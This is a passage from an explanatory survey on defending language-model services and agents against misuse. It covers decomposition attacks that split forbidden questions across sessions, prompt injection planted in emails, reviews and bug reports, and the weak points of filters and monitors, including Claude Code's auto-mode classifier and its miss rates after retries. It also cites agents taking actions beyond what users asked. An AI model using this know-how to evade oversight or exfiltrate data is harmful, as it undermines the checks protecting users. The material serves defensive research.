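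Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come only from filters outside the model. Their proofs cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they leave open whether a probe that reads the model's internal state, such as the one in Anthropic's later classifiers, would work.

A simpler version of the mismatch already occurs in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models are better at understanding disguised text, which a weaker checker may fail to decode. A stronger checker might decode it, but Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as capable as the model would be expensive, and the developer would also have to make sure the filter was safe. A stronger checker may also be easier to mislead with planted instructions, as the GPT-4o classifier in the bomb study suggests.

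Using a model as its own checker has mixed results. Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence does this, and adaptive attacks beat it almost four times as often on Qwen as on Llama. The models also differed in how well they resisted attacks without a defence, so the checker may not explain the whole gap.

More context can help a weak checker as well as a strong one. An exchange classifier can use the prompt to interpret a disguised answer. In the browsing tests, a detector that saw only a screenshot could not determine where a button led, because the address appeared only in the page's code. Even though WARD's design lets it read the page's code, the original pop-ups still succeeded against it 87% to 89% of the time on agents that used both the screenshot and the code.

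### Harm assembled from permitted answers

A check can judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm. An attacker may be able to split a forbidden question into several harmless ones, ask them separately and combine the answers.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues automated this with two language models. The attacker's model wrote the smaller questions, a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs answered them, and the attacker's model used those answers to try to answer the original question. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the filters would normally flag.

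Counting forbidden answers would have missed this attack, because no single answer had to be forbidden. The researchers instead measured how much the attacker learned. If p is the probability that the attacker's model gives the correct option before the attack, and p′ is the probability afterwards, then

impermissible information leakage = p′ × ln(p′ / p).

The logarithm measures how much the probability has grown. Multiplying by p′ gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up confident. For example, rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

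With one attacking model, the divided biology questions had an average leakage of 0.95, roughly equivalent to the probability of the correct option rising from 25% to 81%. A conventional jailbreak that kept rewriting the full question averaged 0.43 and set off the filters 1.15 times per attack, compared with 0.34 times for the divided questions. The divided questions also leaked more on chemistry and with a second attacking model, although one of the four differences was not statistically significant. These figures measure leaked knowledge, not the ability to cause harm, because choosing the right option in a test is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

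When someone splits a harmful goal into separate questions, a better model can give them more useful answers. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, divided 600 harmful goals into five questions each and asked them in separate conversations. The models answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. Another model then combined the answers. Within both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, a panel of LLM judges tended to rate the combined results as more useful when the answers came from larger models. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% of the questions, but those responses often still contained something useful.

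A developer could limit how much a user learns over a whole session. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if a mechanism limits the expected leakage of each answer to ε, and the answers are suitably independent, then k answers leak a total of at most k × ε. A developer who wants to limit the total to 0.5 over 100 questions can therefore let each answer leak at most 0.005. If the most revealing question could leak 0.1, their proposed mechanism would answer with a probability of only 5% and otherwise return nothing useful. Honest users would lose 95% of the value of the answers the mechanism covers. The limit also depends on counting all of an attacker's questions together, which the attacker can prevent by starting a new conversation or account.

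Several groups have therefore tried to link requests across conversations. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to find earlier requests that may serve the same goal, so that a classifier can judge them together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related requests from different accounts in real time, and reports that it detects attacks spread across many accounts better than standard monitors. *TwinGate* (2026) also tracks requests without relying on accounts, and reports a large improvement over earlier defences.

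These systems face a problem that better recognition of harmful content can't solve. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. They might belong to three students with unrelated projects or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the service's records are identical in both cases, any rule that uses only those records has to treat the students and the attacker alike. Sun and colleagues proved this formally. They then tested it on 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do as a whole, each needing about four pieces, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces.

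The table shows the results when the attacker made one attempt at each piece. For the first row, the researchers required a defence to block at most 1% of the harmless requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same pieces blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best practical defence within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect recognition of each piece, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
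| Perfect recognition of each piece, with a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

If the defence keeps one record for everyone, it mistakes unrelated users for an attacker. If it keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker who uses a new account for each piece never appears to have more than one. The last row shows that the missing part of the defence was grouping the requests, though this option is not practical because people combine the answers outside the service.

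Sun and colleagues' version of TwinGate blocked no attacks at the threshold that kept it within the limits. This is consistent with the more positive results for monitoring across accounts, because those monitors can work when an attacker's requests resemble one another more than they resemble everyone else's. Sun and colleagues deliberately included many harmless requests for exactly the same pieces, and they acknowledge that one can't tell from public data how common this situation is on a real service.

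Retries can also undo a defence that works at first. In a test that made attacks easier to distinguish, a simple word-based classifier kept the attacker's success rate at about 9%, and a defence that tracked the pieces kept it at zero. When the attacker could retry each blocked piece once, both rates rose to about 99%.

A service can make this kind of attack harder by linking accounts to real people, charging for new accounts or limiting how many requests each person can make. These measures add information or obstacles that a better classifier cannot, but they also reduce privacy and make the service harder for honest people to use.

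## Passing only typed answers between models in an agent

Attackers can often fool a narrow check, so a developer may do better to assume that the model reading untrusted text will fail, and to limit the harm this can cause. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use software tools for tasks such as sending email, editing files or making payments, because they can act on a planted instruction at once.

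### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads text from outsiders. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the developer assumes that an attacker may control it completely. An ordinary program, the controller, passes things between them.

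Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model outputs a request to summarize VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to show VAR2 to the user. It never receives the text of the email or the summary.

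An instruction in the email therefore never reaches the model that could carry it out. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by adding a request that the user paste private data into a website. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, makes the assistant worse and leaves risks like this one.

Replacing outside text with variable names also prevents the privileged model from basing a decision on that text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The privileged model receives only a name like VAR1, so it can't determine whether any of the emails contains one.

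Willison had already allowed an exception that solves this problem. If the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. Later designs extend the exception to other typed answers: numbers, true/false values and items from a fixed list.

### How much a typed answer can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a typed answer with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits. The developer decides in advance what each value means, so an attacker who controls the quarantined model can only choose among those meanings. If the only values are "meeting request" and "no meeting request", the attacker cannot use the answer to instruct the privileged model to forward the user's mailbox.

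Numbers need a limit on their size. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and items from a list. They reason that a number can't contain a command because commands need free text. But a 300-digit number can hold about 997 bits, enough to encode about 210 lower-case letters and spaces. The privileged model is unlikely to decode such a number and obey a command hidden in it, and a developer can rule this out by allowing only a small range of numbers.

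Lists and repeated calls add capacity too. A list of k items, each with n possible values, carries up to k × log₂ n bits, which is why Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak through repeated calls in CaMeL, a two-model system from Google DeepMind that Willison credits with addressing a flaw in the original pattern. CaMeL turns the user's request into a small program and checks where each piece of data goes, but the loop that retries failed programs ran outside those checks. Each attempt could reveal one bit of a secret through whether a security rule stopped it, and enough retries could reveal the whole secret.

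### Scoring reviews for a shopping agent

An online shopping agent relies on product reviews, but any reviewer can plant an instruction in one. In the design by Jacob and colleagues, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is to the product. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible pairs, so each review can pass on at most log₂ 121, or about 6.9, bits of information.

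The software then takes the median of each score, which limits the effect of one hostile review. Suppose five reviews have support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 8 and the mean is 8.2. If an attacker gets any one of these reviews scored 0, the median is still 8, while the mean could fall to 6.4. An attacker who controls three of the five reviews can set the median to any value, as can one who controls a product's only review. The privileged model therefore also receives the number of reviews.

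The design treats only the reviews as untrusted, so the privileged model still reads the rest of the product page as ordinary text. A dishonest seller could put an instruction in the product description and bypass the scoring.

### Three agents with and without typed answers

Jacob and colleagues also built agents that schedule meetings and fix software bugs. The scheduling agent's quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns a list of times chosen from fixed hourly slots. It puts the description of the meeting in a variable that the privileged model can't read.

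Fixing a bug takes more information. The quarantined model reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. It describes each place by file number, first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that has not seen the report uses these answers to write three plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one but returns only the plan's number, and the privileged model carries out that plan.

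The table compares each agent with an ordinary version that reads the untrusted text directly.

| Agent | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed answers | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

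Typed answers didn't measurably reduce the first two agents' performance. The bug-fixing agent solved 81 of 180 bugs with typed answers and 123 without them, probably because line numbers and categories can't replace the written explanations in reports. The researchers also needed considerable trial and error to find a set of answers that worked.

In each test, an attack counted as successful only if it caused one specific hijack. The shopping agent had to visit the right product's page and then choose something else. The scheduling agent had to put private text from the user's calendar into an email, and the bug-fixing agent had to add an unrelated file. Jacob and colleagues exclude attacks that mislead the agent with false information, and acknowledge that an attacker could still get the quarantined model to return misleading answers. The zeros therefore show that planted commands did not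 reach the tools, but not that the typed answers were correct.

The planted text was also written to make the agent take a forbidden action, not to distort the typed answers. An attacker who knew the design would target the answers. For instance, a hostile bug report might blame a bug on working login code, and the privileged model might then change a security check that needed no repair. In a project with 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, an answer naming a single suspicious place can carry about 34 bits, nearly five times as much as a review's two scores.

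### Labels that record trust

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to data as it moves through an agent. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If a tool returns data that would make the privileged model's context less trusted, FIDES hides the data in a variable.

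Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows the agent to take a consequential action only if the decision to act and the details of the action come from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send information only to people who already have permission to read it.

FIDES can also record how much information an answer could carry. True/false values rank lowest, followed by items from a list and then free text. A policy can then let an untrusted true/false value influence a tool while barring untrusted text. In the meeting example, the quarantined model first reports whether any email asks for a meeting, and the privileged model reads only that one bit. If the answer is yes, a second call puts the date and participants in a variable, which goes to the calendar without the privileged model reading it. An attacker can still add a false meeting to the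 calendar, but can't make the agent do anything else.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace messaging software. The table shows the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly. The completion rates come from runs without attacks and are simple averages over the four settings.

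| Agent | Successful attacks, no policy checks | Successful attacks, policy checks | Tasks completed, no policy checks | Tasks completed, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables that the model can never open | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

Without policy checks, 21 attacks still worked against FIDES because the privileged model could open a variable and read the untrusted text inside. A quarantined model protects an agent only if something also stops the privileged model from reading the same text. Making the variables impossible to open stopped it without any policy, but the agent could then do fewer tasks.

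When both agents ran with the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a model better at reasoning. But FIDES with GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than an agent without the checks.

These tests did not include typed answers because Costa and colleagues found that most of the tasks didn't need them, so the results don't show whether it is safe to let an untrusted true/false value influence a tool. Typed answers might have recovered some of the lost tasks, since more than 40% of tasks in banking and messaging required the agent to choose its actions based on what it read.

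### When to trust an answer from an untrusted source

A typed answer is still untrusted, because an attacker may have chosen it. Before it can control a tool, someone has to decide to treat it as trusted, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. In their example, a quarantined model gives an email one of a few fixed tags, and the program endorses the tag so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. With n tags, each endorsement lets an attacker pass at most log₂ n bits of information.

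The developer has to fix the list of tags in advance, or the limit disappears. In the programming language that Garby and colleagues designed, a program also can't inspect the untrusted tag and then endorse it, because anything it does in response to untrusted data is itself untrusted. It has to make an endorsed copy, compare the copy with the list, and release the copy only if it matches. Otherwise it returns the original, which is still untrusted, and sensitive tools refuse it.

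One endorsed answer might also influence which code the agent runs next, and that code might endorse something else. As a safeguard, the program can mark every endorsed value and never endorse a marked value again. Garby and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that endorsing data can't expose secrets, but they have not formally proved the limit on bits.

Many useful values, such as account numbers and payment amounts, don't fit on a short list. The researchers tested a banking agent that could endorse these values without restricting them to a list. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Forbidding endorsement blocks this attack, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 75% to 62.5% for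 one model and from 65% to 54% for another.

A stricter system, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), never raises the trust level of a quarantined model's answer, whatever its type. None of 949 attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, but the label checks reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by nearly half, from 53.0% to 29.0%. Without the checks, only four attacks succeeded, because SPA writes its whole plan before it reads any untrusted data.

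Typed answers might stop more attacks when the attacker supplies false data instead of instructions. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice with the attacker's account number. The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the wrong person. They suggest that future systems could recover some of the lost tasks by endorsing particular values after an explicit check.

### When one bit is enough

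The limit on bits restricts what an attacker can tell the privileged model, but not the damage that a wrong answer does.

Suppose a quarantined model reads an invoice and reports whether it is genuine, and software pays the invoice if the answer is yes. If the account number and amount also come from the invoice, one false "yes" sends the attacker whatever amount the invoice lists. If the software takes the account number from the company's own list of suppliers and caps the amount, the same mistake can at worst pay a real supplier money it wasn't owed.

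Code review is riskier because the attacker's program is already in the proposed change, so the model's answer doesn't have to contain it. A single "safe to merge" answer lets that program run with whatever access the software has. The log example has a similar risk if a single "benign" answer closes the alert.

A design that passes fewer bits between models isn't necessarily safer. A hostile review can pass on almost seven bits and cause a poor purchase, while a one-bit answer can cause malicious code to be merged. A developer can reduce the damage by changing what the answer triggers, for example by delaying payments for a day, merging changes into a test version first, or letting the model reorder alerts but not close them.

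### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, relies on a one-bit decision of this kind. It originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier decides instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12, 2026 this was the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

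Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that can read files and edit the project it is working on without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier that runs on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Fixed rules that forbid an action or require the user's approval apply before the classifier runs. The classifier first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reads the same material again, reasons about it and makes a final decision.

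The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and everything its tools returned, including web pages and file contents. An instruction planted on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. If the agent tries to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block this without seeing the page that prompted it, because the user never asked for the passwords to be sent. But an attacker who has hijacked the agent still controls the text of the command, which the classifier has to read.

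Withholding text can deprive the classifier of information it needs. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the job's number came from a search or the agent made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tools' results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages along with the explanations and results, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. More context did help the exchange classifier in Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which needed the prompt to interpret a disguised answer. Anthropic suspects that in auto mode, the extra text made the record harder to read and let the agent's view of events influence the decision.

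The software also has to track which instructions came from the user. When the main agent gives a task to a helper agent, the task appears as a user message in the input of the classifier that monitors the helper. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handoff, when it can still compare the task with the user's actual request.

Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

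| Stage | Real actions wrongly blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick yes or no | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

As in the constitutional classifiers' cascade, the software blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The reasoning stage therefore removed most of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

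After a block, the agent can try another approach. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If attempts to steal data were independent, a 5.7% miss rate would let at least one of three succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 succeed 69% of the time. Attempts may not be independent, though, because a classifier that blocks an action once will often block a similar one.

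### Comparing the classifier with people

Without the classifier, a person often clicks "approve" without reading the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Developers may be more careful when protecting their own code, since the testers had none of their own work at stake.

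Apollo Research, a safety organisation, then attacked the classifier by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also fell on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Adding this context fits with the decision to withhold the agent's explanations, because software can look up these facts without relying on the agent's account.

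Another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections on each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so this result shows little about the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was on. The attacks were tuned against an older Claude model, not against either company's reviewer, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

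Anthropic has since told the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
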